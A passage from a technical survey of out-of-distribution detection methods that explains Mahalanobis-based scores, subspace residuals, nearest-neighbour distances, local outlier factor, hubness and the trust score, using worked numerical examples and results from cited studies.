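The matrix Σ has another name in statistics, the *within-class scatter matrix* S_w, as Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, point out. It describes how examples spread around their own class centre. Its counterpart, the *between-class scatter matrix* S_b, describes how the class centres spread around the overall mean, with each class weighted by its number of examples. The two add up to the ordinary covariance matrix of all the embeddings:

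C = S_w + S_b.

In the small example, each class has variances of 4 and 0.25, so S_w has these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The class centres lie 3 to either side of the overall mean, (3, 0), along the first axis, so the diagonal of S_b is 9 and 0. Adding the two matrices gives variances of 13 and 0.25 for the data as a whole.

*Whitening* is a change of coordinates that makes the within-class scatter equal in all directions. It starts by writing Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance λ_d along each of them. The new coordinates are w = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀz. In other words, the data are rotated onto these directions and each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation. The squared Euclidean distance between a whitened embedding and a whitened centre is

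(z − μ_k)ᵀ U Λ⁻¹ Uᵀ (z − μ_k) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) = M_k(z).

The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance after whitening. In the example, whitening halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. P moves to (1.25, 0), Q moves to (0, 4), and the centre of class 2 moves to (3, 0). The squared distance to the nearest centre is then 1.25² ≈ 1.56 for P and 4² = 16 for Q, so Q is farther than P, whereas P was farther before whitening.

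If the classes are Gaussian, the squared distance of a class member from its own centre follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. In two dimensions, the share of members beyond a squared distance t is exp(−t/2), so 95% of them have a squared distance below 5.99. About 46% of the members of class 1 lie farther out than P, but only about one in 3,000 lies farther out than Q. A threshold of 5.99 would accept P and flag Q.

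The squared distance is the sum over directions d of l_d²/λ_d, where l_d is how far z lies from the centre along direction d and λ_d is the variance along that direction. Each direction adds 1 on average to the squared distance of a class member, however little the data vary along it. A deviation of 0.1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore counts as much as a deviation of 20 along one with a standard deviation of 2. This is desirable if the low-variance directions carry information about OOD inputs, but not if they carry only noise.

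### Directions the classifier hardly uses

Kamoi and Kobayashi examined this with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose embedding has 512 dimensions. They ordered the embedding's directions by the variance of the training data along each, and fitted a simple linear classifier to different subsets of them. The classifier got 94.1% of the images right using the first nine directions, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, it got 20.5% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

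For detecting house numbers, the ranking was the opposite. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.881 when computed from only the nine directions of largest within-class variance, and 0.941 when computed from only the other 503. The full distance had an AUROC of 0.939, so including the first nine did not help. House numbers spread out more than CIFAR-10 images even along directions where the training data barely vary, and dividing by the small variances makes this difference large enough to detect.

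Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the classes altogether. Their *marginal Mahalanobis distance* fits one Gaussian to all the embeddings and measures the distance to the overall mean μ:

M₀(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ).

It also scored 0.939. The model of the individual classes, which was the reason for proposing Lee and colleagues' detector, therefore contributes little to the detector's success on this test.

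If the Mahalanobis distance uses information that the classifier mostly discards, it should combine well with a method based on the classifier's confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding ODIN's score to a version of the marginal distance that combines several layers. They tuned the combination on images of house numbers and tested it on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN alone scored 0.811, the marginal distance 0.881 and the two together 0.969. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, however, the combination scored 0.564, far below the marginal distance's 0.767. The two scores contain different information, but weights tuned on one kind of OOD data may fail on another.

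The marginal distance also has a weakness, since it can give low scores to points that lie between classes. In the small example, the lowest possible score is at (3, 0), in the gap between the two classes. P, which is close to this gap, scores 0.02, while Q scores 16.69. A near-OOD input that combines features of several known classes could land in such a gap.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that the marginal distance did badly on near OOD. Its AUROC was 0.529, barely above chance, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and 0.838 with the datasets swapped. Barkley and colleagues got a much better result on the second task using the same single-Gaussian detector with the large DINOv3 model, which suggests that a better embedding can make up for much of the weakness.

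### Subtracting the distance to the data as a whole

The class-based Mahalanobis distance also did poorly in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, with an AUROC of 0.749. They looked at each direction separately and found that CIFAR-10 images lay farther out than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions of largest variance. The two datasets had similar distances in the remaining directions, and including these in the sum obscured the difference in the first 120.

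Ren and colleagues reproduced the problem with artificial data in 1,024 dimensions. Every coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two class centres differed only in the first coordinate, at −1 and 1. The OOD points had a first coordinate of −3 or 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest centre, which adds 64 to their squared distance. Ordinary variation in the other coordinates largely hides this increase, as it did for the single shifted coordinate in the previous section, because it gives the squared distance a standard deviation of about 45. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.83, and the measured value was 0.831.

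Their remedy, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts the marginal distance from the distance to each class:

R_k(z) = M_k(z) − M₀(z),

and the OOD score is the smallest R_k(z). This amounts to comparing two explanations of the input. Since a Gaussian's log density is −½ times the squared distance plus a constant, −½R_k(z) is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more probable z is under class k than under the single broad Gaussian. A peculiarity that is equally improbable under both makes no difference. On the artificial data, the relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

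In the small example, the broad Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and variances 13 and 0.25. The marginal distance of P is 0.5²/13 = 0.02, and that of Q is 3²/13 + 2²/0.25 = 16.69. Subtracting these from 1.56 and 16 gives the last row of the table.

| OOD score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to nearest centre | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1.56 | 16 |
| Squared marginal Mahalanobis distance | 0.02 | 16.69 |
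| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 1.54 | −0.69 |

The order reverses again, and P now has the higher score because it lies near the gap between the classes, where the broad Gaussian fits well and the class Gaussians fit less well. If the clouds are Gaussian, about 7% of ID inputs score higher than P, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would still accept both points.

Q has the same score as the centre of class 1, because its second coordinate adds 16 to both distances and cancels. A point at (0, 1000) would also score −0.69. This cancellation is general. After whitening, S_w is the same in all directions, and C differs from it only in the directions along which the class centres differ, at most K − 1 for K classes. In all other directions, M_k and M₀ are identical, so their contributions cancel exactly. With ten classes and a 512-dimensional embedding, the relative distance therefore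 depends on only nine combinations of the features. It is more sensitive to near OOD inputs that fall between or beyond the known classes, but it ignores the other 503 directions, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the signal for house numbers in directions that contribute little to classification.

The following AUROCs from Ren and colleagues are for near-OOD inputs. The DNA data consist of sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and sixty unknown ones. BERT is a language model, ViT is an image model, and fine-tuning means further training on the ID classes.

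| ID data and OOD data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Known and unknown bacteria | Convolutional network, trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained only | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CLINC150, known and unknown intents | BERT, pretrained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
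| CLINC150, known and unknown intents | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |

The relative distance works much better than the plain distance in networks that were not fine-tuned on the task, but slightly worse in the fine-tuned ViT and BERT. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not distinguish the classes, leaving little to subtract. In the two networks trained from scratch, softmax confidence, the simplest baseline, scored 0.801 and 0.665, so the relative distance improved on it much less than on the plain distance.

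On the DNA data, the relative distance was also more stable during training. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance's AUROC rose along with the accuracy. With the plain distance, choosing the most accurate version of this network would therefore have meant choosing one of the worse detectors.

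Ren and colleagues seem to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi about which directions matter. When Ren and colleagues kept only the directions of largest variance, AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 peaked at 0.797 with 76 directions, and removing those directions made detection worse. One difference is in the OOD data, since house numbers are far from CIFAR-10, while the two CIFAR datasets are close to each other. Which directions work best also depends on the network, so no fixed cut-off will suit every one. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the analysis on modern image models, some needed only a few high-variance directions to detect well, others needed most of them, and one ViT did best with mainly low-variance directions.

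Another option is to keep all the directions but change their weights. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix, which raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.69 to 0.80 across four near-OOD tests. The adjustment also improved the relative distance, which suggests that subtracting the marginal distance does not fully solve the problem.

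### Distance to the subspace of the training features

If the low-variance directions carry much of the signal for far OOD, a detector can also measure them directly, without class centres. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, proposed a method of this kind called DIME. It finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the training embeddings, using a singular value decomposition, and treats the flat subspace that they span as the region where ID inputs belong. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the score is the length of the part of z that lies outside the subspace:

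r(z) = ‖z − VVᵀz‖.

In the small example, the obvious subspace is the horizontal line through both centres. P lies on this line, so its residual is 0, while Q's is 2. A point at (1000, 0) also has a residual of 0, even though it is far from every training example. The residual therefore fails where the relative distance works, and vice versa. The residual also needs no labels, so it can work with a network that predicts a number instead of a class.

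The main choice is how many directions to keep. Sjögren and Trygg tried subspaces that explained between 90% and 100% of the training variance. Keeping 99% gave the best median result, and keeping all of it gave the worst. They attribute this to overfitting, but it would also happen if the training embeddings varied at least slightly in every direction, because the complete subspace would then be the whole space and every input would have a residual of zero.

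They compared DIME with other detectors on clothing photographs, CIFAR images and text, mostly using OOD inputs such as noise, blurred or badly cropped pictures, and textures. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, measures how well a detector ranks inputs. The class-based Mahalanobis distance scored 0.19 lower than DIME on average, and 0.24 lower with Lee and colleagues' pixel changes added. The marginal distance scored only 0.055 lower, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.557). This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that class information helps little in detecting far-OOD inputs, but it gives no clear reason to prefer DIME to a single Gaussian.

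Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the residual with the class scores, to cover inputs that lie close to the subspace but fit no class. The method first shifts the origin of the embedding so that the last layer's constant terms disappear. It then finds the main directions of the training data and computes the residual r(z) as before. It multiplies the residual by a constant α, chosen so that the average scaled residual on training data equals the average highest class score. The result serves as the score of an additional, "virtual" class, and the softmax probability of that class is the OOD score. It ranks inputs in the same order as

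α r(z) − ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the score of class j and the sum runs over the real classes. A large residual raises the OOD score, and high class scores lower it. The second term, with its minus sign, is an existing detector known as the *energy* score.

The table gives AUROCs for BiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. The average covers the pictures of textures, the iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, and two other OOD datasets.

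| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual alone | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| Energy alone | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

The residual works very well for textures but poorly for iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its average length, which was 8.16 for textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist, the lowest average of the four datasets. Combining the two parts worked better than using either alone on both datasets, but ViM still came third on iNaturalist, behind two methods that do not use the residual. With a ViT pretrained on a larger set of images, ViM scored 0.962 against 0.960 for the Mahalanobis distance, a smaller lead than before.

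Later comparisons with more networks show no consistent winner. Across 44 ImageNet models, Müller and Hein report an average FPR95 of 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance, 41.8% for the relative version and 41.9% for ViM. Across 12 models, Janiak and colleagues found 37.2% for both Mahalanobis versions and 38.2% for ViM. The choice of network mattered far more. In Müller and Hein's tests, the FPR95 of the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 19.7% with EVA02, a large model, to 95.5% with a ResNet-50 trained by the supervised contrastive method. Scaling every embedding to length 1 lowered the ResNet-50's figure to 44.5%.

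## Distance to the nearest training examples

A centre describes a class well only if the class's embeddings form a single cluster around it. Suppose the embeddings of the class "boat" form two clusters, one for sailing boats and one for container ships. The class centre lies in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar input that lands at the centre has distance 0 from it, whether or not the distance uses a covariance matrix. The input's distance to the nearest training examples would be large.

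Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used distance to the nearest training examples to build a post-hoc detector for neural networks. They ran a statistical test on their embeddings, which rejected the hypothesis that the classes were Gaussian. With hundreds or thousands of examples per class, such a test also detects departures too small to matter, so the detector's performance is a better argument for it.

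### The procedure

1. Run every training example through the network and take its penultimate features φ(x).
2. Divide each feature vector by its own length, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and store the result.
3. For a new input, compute z in the same way and measure its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
4. Sort these distances. The k-th smallest, r_k(z), is the OOD score.

*Catalyst* (2026) instead averages the k smallest distances, a change that made little difference in Sun and colleagues' tests. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance, which gives the same ranking because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) for vectors u and v of length 1. Like DIME's residual, the score needs no class labels. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for networks that predict material properties, includes it with 20 and with 50 neighbours.

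Step 2, scaling each feature vector to length 1, lowered Sun and colleagues' average FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points to 38.5%, so without it the detector must have accepted nearly every OOD image. They attribute this to the feature norm (the vector's length), which tends to be larger for ID inputs. Suppose two ID vectors of length 20 are 60° apart, and an OOD vector of length 5 is 75° from the nearest ID vector. The two ID vectors are 20 apart, but because the OOD vector is short, it is only 19.3 from the nearest ID vector. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 and 1.22, so the OOD vector is farther away.

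In the small example, class 1 is centred on the origin, so scaling would scatter its members around a circle, and the unscaled distances are more useful. With 500 training examples per class and k = 10, the tenth-nearest neighbour should be about 0.25 from P and 1.3 from Q, compared with 0.2 from a class centre. P is therefore ordinary and Q is not, as with the Mahalanobis distance, but the neighbour distance doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix.

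### Distance as a measure of density

If k of the n training examples lie within a distance r_k(z) of z, one can estimate the density of the training data at z by dividing the share k/n by the volume of that neighbourhood. Vectors of length 1 with m features lie on a sphere whose surface has m − 1 dimensions, so the estimate is

p̂(z) = k / (c n r_k(z)^(m−1)),

where c is a constant. A small neighbour distance means a high density. The estimate assumes only that the density is roughly constant within the neighbourhood, so a class can have any shape, including two clumps.

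With k = 1, a single mislabelled or atypical training example can make every input near it look familiar. A larger k reduces the effect of such examples, but the neighbourhood may then extend well beyond the training data that resembles the input. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and selected 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 50 neighbours are 1% of a class. For CIFAR-100, 200 neighbours are 40% of a class, and for ImageNet, 1,000 neighbours are most of a class. When k covers this much of a class, the score is closer to a distance from the whole class than to a measure of local density.

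Sun and colleagues also proved an optimality theorem. They assume that a fraction ε of the test inputs is OOD, and that OOD inputs never occur where the ID density is above a certain level but are equally likely everywhere else, with a constant density c₀. By Bayes' rule, the probability that z is ID is

(1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)],

where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD inputs. The optimal classifier accepts z if this probability is at least some chosen value β. When the level that bounds the OOD region is βεc₀/((1 − β)(1 − ε)), this amounts to accepting z wherever p_in(z) reaches that level. Replacing p_in by the estimate p̂ gives the condition

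r_k(z) ≤ [ (1 − β)(1 − ε) k / (β ε c n c₀) ]^(1/(m−1)),

which is simply a threshold on the neighbour distance.

The theorem shows that the detector is equivalent to an optimal classifier that uses the same *estimated* density, but not that the estimate is accurate. For accuracy, Sun and colleagues cite a bound on the average error, of the order (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + 1/√k. With n = 50,000 training images, m = 512 features and k = 50, the first term is 0.987, and a million times more data would only lower it to 0.96. If the detector works well in 512 dimensions, either the embeddings must vary in far fewer directions or a rough ranking of densities must be enough. The assumption about OOD inputs also suits far-OOD inputs better than near-OOD inputs, which lie close to the training data.

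### Results by dataset

Sun and colleagues compared neighbour distance with the Mahalanobis distance in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the network once in the standard way and once with the supervised contrastive loss. The table gives the FPR95 for five OOD datasets.

| OOD data | Mahalanobis, standard | Neighbours, standard | Mahalanobis, contrastive | Neighbours, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
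| SVHN | 9.2% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| LSUN | 67.7% | 18.5% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| iSUN | 6.0% | 24.7% | 33.6% | 20.1% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% | 13.0% | 8.1% |
| Places365 | 83.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 23.0% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% | 16.52% | 11.07% |

With standard training, the Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on three of the five datasets. Neighbour distance did better on average because the Mahalanobis distance did very badly on the scene photographs of LSUN and Places365. On Textures, one of those three datasets, neighbour distance had the higher AUROC (0.950 against 0.929). With contrastive training, neighbour distance was better on every dataset except SVHN, where both methods were close to perfect. It was also better on CIFAR-100, which served as the near-OOD dataset, with an FPR95 of 38.8% against 45.5%.

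Scaling the features to length 1 can also improve the Mahalanobis distance considerably, as it did for Müller and Hein's ResNet-50, so a fair comparison should scale them for both methods. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) did this in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* with a DenseNet image classifier. Neighbour distance still had a lower average FPR95 than the Mahalanobis distance, at 18.5% against 44.6% for CIFAR-10 and 47.2% against 56.9% for CIFAR-100.

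On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 54.7% for neighbour distance, 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 58.4% for the energy score, which uses only the class scores. Neighbour distance had a lower average than energy only because of Textures, where it had 10.9% against 53.7%. Energy did better on iNaturalist and both collections of scenes, and its average AUROC was higher. Contrastive training reduced the average FPR95 of neighbour distance to 38.5%, and capping unusually large activations as well reduced it to 26.5%.

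Later studies often rank the Mahalanobis distance above neighbour distance, among them *Don't Collapse Your Features*, which favours a multi-scale version of it.

### Classes of different density

A single threshold on the neighbour distance applies equally to all regions, even if some classes are tight and others loose. For example, a line might contain a dense cluster of training examples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a sparse cluster at 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A new input A at 1.5 is 0.5 outside the dense cluster, which is five times the spacing within that cluster. A new input B at 15 is in the middle of the sparse cluster. With k = 2, the neighbour distance is 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so any threshold that flags A also flags B.

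The *local outlier factor*, which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Let d_k(b) be the distance from a training example b to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The *reachability distance* from a to b is the ordinary distance, but never less than d_k(b):

reach(a, b) = max( d_k(b), ‖a − b‖ ).

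This lower limit evens out chance differences between points that are all very close to b. The local density at a is the inverse of the average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours N(a):

lrd(a) = 1 / mean of reach(a, b) over b in N(a).

The factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of a itself:

LOF(a) = [ mean of lrd(b) over b in N(a) ] / lrd(a).

A value near 1 means that the input's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours, and a much larger value means that the input is more isolated than its neighbours.

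The neighbours of A are the examples at 1 and 0.9. Their reachability distances from A are 0.5 and 0.6, so the density at A is 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82. Each of these two neighbours has reachability distances of 0.1 and 0.2 to its own neighbours, so its density is 1/0.15 ≈ 6.67. B's neighbours, at 14 and 16, are 1 away from it, but each is 2 from its own second neighbour, so the lower limit applies and both reachability distances are 2.

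| Input | Distance to second neighbour | Density at input | Density at neighbours | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outside the dense cluster | 0.6 | 1.82 | 6.67 | 3.67 |
| B, inside the sparse cluster | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The factor ranks A as far more unusual than B. But in a neural network's embedding, correcting for local density can make detection worse. Sun and colleagues applied the correction to the same contrastive CIFAR-10 embeddings and got an average FPR95 of 40.1%, compared with 11.1% for plain neighbour distance. The AUROCs were closer, at 0.935 and 0.979. Contrastive training may already make the classes similarly dense, which leaves little to correct. Dividing by the local density also makes ordinary images at the edge of a tight class look unusual.

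### Hubs

In high-dimensional data, a few examples, called *hubs*, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Examples that are among the nearest neighbours of hardly any others are called *antihubs*. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) drew 10,000 points from a standard normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. The average count is always five, but the skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

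Hubs arise because points near the mean are closer to all the others. In d dimensions, a point at distance a from the mean has an expected squared distance of d + a² to the rest. For d = 100, a² is about 100 for a typical point but about 73 for a point two standard deviations closer to the mean. Their expected squared distances are 200 and 173, and the difference of 27 is almost one standard deviation of the squared distance between two random points. Nearest neighbours come from the extreme low end of the distances, so this difference puts the more central point on many more nearest-neighbour lists.

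Real data usually form several clusters, and hubs tend to lie near their centres. Across 50 real datasets, the skewness correlated more strongly with the intrinsic dimension (0.80) than with the number of recorded features (0.62). Hubs should therefore be less of a problem in an embedding of low intrinsic dimension than its number of features suggests.

Antihubs cause false alarms. An ID input that happens to lie far from the mean is far from nearly everything, and gets a high score for that reason alone. Radovanović and colleagues showed this with uniformly distributed data, which contain no true outliers. The difference between the largest and the smallest distance to the fifth neighbour grew with the number of dimensions.

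The opposite problem occurs at the centre of a cloud, where an OOD input can get a lower score than almost any real ID input. In 100 dimensions, standard normal data lie about 10 from their mean, give or take 0.7, so practically no training examples fall near it. An OOD input exactly at the mean is about 10 from a typical training example, while two training examples are typically 14 apart. The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. Scaling vectors to length 1 keeps inputs away from the origin, but an input can still land in the middle of one class's region on the sphere.

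Another method counts how many training examples would have the new input among *their* nearest neighbours, and flags the input if there are few. *CFOF* (2019) explains that this fails in high-dimensional data because most points are antihubs, so most become outliers with identical scores. Other methods adjust the distances to reduce the number of hubs, and *scikit-hubness* (2019) provides software for this.

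### Training with subsets of features

Ghosal and colleagues tackled high dimensionality in general rather than hubs in particular. Their concern is that irrelevant features blur the distances between embeddings.

Ghosal and colleagues' method, *Subspace Nearest Neighbor*, changes how the network is trained. An ordinary classifier computes a class's score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding all the products. Ghosal and colleagues add only the largest products. If the products are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 and the network keeps two, the score is 5 instead of 4.5. Each class therefore relies on a limited set of features, which can differ from one input to the next. They kept a quarter of the DenseNet's 342 features. At test time, the detector still searches for neighbours using the whole feature vector, scaled to length 1.

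With CIFAR-100 as ID data, this training lowered the average FPR95 of neighbour distance from 47.2% to 31.3%, and classification accuracy rose slightly. With CIFAR-10, the FPR95 fell from 18.5% to 15.0% for far OOD and from 58.3% to 50.1% for near OOD. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 improved less, from 53.1% to 46.0%. With the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, random subsets of features gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, and training on the smallest products instead of the largest gave 64.0%.

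The results support the training method more clearly than they support the explanation of why it works. Ghosal and colleagues derive a lower bound on how well the estimated density separates ID from OOD inputs, and this bound weakens as the number of features grows. A weaker bound does not prove that detection gets worse, and the detector still searches all 342 features. The training may have reduced the number of directions in which the embeddings vary, or it may have produced better features. Because the complete method changes training, it is not post-hoc.

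### Storage and search

The detector has to store the training embeddings. For ImageNet-1K's roughly 1.28 million training images, embeddings of 768 four-byte numbers take up 3.9 GB. A Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 class means (3.1 MB) and one covariance matrix (2.4 MB), about 5.4 MB altogether, or roughly 700 times less. An exact search takes nearly a billion multiplications per input, while whitening the input and comparing it with 1,000 whitened class means takes about 1.4 million, a similar ratio.

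In practice, the search can still be fast. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for nearest-neighbour search, with a ResNet-50 whose embeddings have 2,048 features. Classifying an ImageNet image and searching all the training embeddings took 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 for softmax confidence, which needs no search. Their Mahalanobis detector took 35.8 milliseconds, probably because of how it was implemented, since the formula needs little arithmetic.

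Most of the stored vectors are also unnecessary. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the average FPR95 rose from 38.5% to 39.2% with contrastive training and fell from 54.7% to 54.3% with standard training. The search no longer added any measurable time. With 768 features per image, the 1% sample would take up about 39 MB.

Scaling k in proportion to the sample size keeps the neighbourhood about the same size. Using 10 neighbours instead of 1,000 raises the relative error of the density estimate, which is about 1/√k, from 3% to 32%. But the distance to the kth neighbour varies as the density to the power −1/d, where d is the number of directions in which the embeddings vary. If d is around 20, a 32% error in the density changes the distance by less than 2%. A random sample may still leave too few examples of a rare class.

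*Approximate search* reduces the time without discarding vectors. A common version links each stored vector to some of its neighbours and moves from link to link towards the new input, so it compares the input with only a small part of the collection. Hubs connect many parts of this network of links, and *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) finds that they speed up the search. An approximate search can miss a true neighbour and return a more distant one, so any error in the k-th distance is an overestimate. The threshold should therefore come from distances computed with the same approximate search, or the detector will flag too many ID inputs.

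## Comparing the predicted class with the other classes

An input can be close to its predicted class and just as close to another, so a short distance doesn't show that the label is right. Ratio criteria compare the distance to the predicted class with the distance to other classes. They test whether the label is plausible, assuming the input belongs to one of the known classes. The relative Mahalanobis distance also compares two distances, but the second is the distance to the training data as a whole.

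### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a simple criterion of this kind, the *trust score*.

1. For each class, measure how far every training example is from its k-th nearest neighbour within the class. Drop the fraction α of examples with the largest distances, which are those in the sparsest regions.
2. For a new input x, find the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
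3. Find the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first:

ξ(x) = d(x, nearest other class) / d(x, predicted class).

A score above 1 means the predicted class is nearer than any other. Higher values mean more trust, the reverse of an OOD score.

The first step guards against stray examples. Suppose an input lies 1 away from its predicted class and 4 away from the nearest other class, so its score is 4. A single example mislabelled as that other class, at a distance of 0.5 from the input, would lower the score to 0.5. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by cross-validation. The distances can be computed on the raw inputs or on any embedding, and they can be measured to the centre of each class instead of its nearest example.

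In the small example, using the class centres to represent the classes, P has a trust score of 3.5/2.5 = 1.4 and Q has 6.32/2 = 3.16. Q scores higher even though its squared Mahalanobis distance of 16 is far above the limit of 5.99. Both results can hold because they measure different things. Q looks unlike the members of class 1, but if it comes from either class, the probability that it comes from class 1 is 99%, compared with 68% for P.

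### Far from every class

The point (−60, 0) is thirty standard deviations from the centre of class 1, and its trust score is 66/60 = 1.1. The distances from any point to the two centres can differ by at most 6, the distance between the centres. If the predicted class is the nearer one, at distance d₁, the score therefore lies between 1 and 1 + 6/d₁, so it tends to 1 as the point moves away in any direction.

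In the example, a threshold of 1.3 accepts about 95% of the ID inputs and rejects the 5% closest to the midpoint between the classes. It also accepts every point on the first axis from the edge of that rejected region out to (−20, 0), ten standard deviations from the centre. Beyond a distance of 20 it rejects everything. The score therefore flags far OOD inputs, but the distance at which it starts to do so depends on the gap between the classes instead of their spread.

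A low score can therefore mean that an input lies between two classes or far from all of them. The point (−60, 0) scores lower than P, yet if it belongs to one of the two classes, that class is almost certainly class 1. Using Mahalanobis distances doesn't solve the problem. After whitening, Q is 4 from its own centre and 5 from the other, so its ratio drops to 1.25, below P's 1.4. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the odds between two equally common classes depend on the *difference* between the squared distances, which is 9 for Q and 1.5 for P. Q has the lower ratio, even though the odds favour its class more strongly, because it is far from both centres.

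### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved a theorem about the trust score, but it concerns agreement with the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which always picks the most probable class for an input. They assume that each class lies mostly on a smooth d-dimensional surface, with a noise share below α. They also assume a margin γ such that if an input's distance to the dense region of class i is less than 1 − γ times its distance to that of class j, then class i is more probable than class j.

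With enough training data, two statements then hold with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers:

- if ξ(x) < 1 − γ − e₁, the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one;
- if 1/ξ(x) < 1 − γ − e₂, the two agree.

The terms e₁ and e₂ shrink as the estimates of the dense regions improve. With γ = 0.2 and negligible errors, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement, a score above 1.25 implies agreement, and a score in between implies neither.

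A prediction that agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier can still be wrong. If 60% of patients with certain measurements have disease A and 40% have disease B, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts A for all of them and is wrong for 40% of them. Jiang and colleagues say that the theorem identifies unreasonable decisions but does not guarantee that errors will be detected. Agreement is useless for an input from an unknown class, because the Bayes-optimal classifier also has to pick a known class and is therefore wrong.

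The theorem relies on estimating each class's dense region, the part that remains after removing the least dense fraction α. The error of this estimate is the largest distance from a point in either the true or the estimated region to the other region. With the best choice of k, and ignoring logarithms, it is of the order

max{ n^(−1/(2d)), n^(−1/(2β+d)) },

where n is the number of training examples and β, which is at least 1, describes how the density changes at the region's edge. The rate depends on the intrinsic dimension d and not on the number of recorded features, even when the noise spreads in all directions. But it can still be very slow. Halving the first term takes 4^d times as many examples, which is 16 times as many for d = 2 and about a trillion times as many for d = 20.

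### How well the trust score finds errors

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five tabular datasets, with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each. They ranked the test examples by trust score and measured the classifier's accuracy on the examples above each percentile. The trust score separated right from wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence. It also beat a ratio that compares the two nearest classes without using the prediction. On handwritten digits, the trust score's lead over confidence shrank as a network trained longer and became more accurate.

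The trust score worked much less well on images. They measured distances between the class scores, between the activations of the preceding layer, and between those activations reduced to 20 dimensions. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the trust score was little or no better than confidence, and they call the outcome on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". The choice of layer made little difference in these tests, although elsewhere in the paper they say that later layers generally work better. High accuracy could explain the small gains on the first three datasets, where the networks classified between 93.6% and 99.1% of the images correctly, but not the result on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was only 70.5%.

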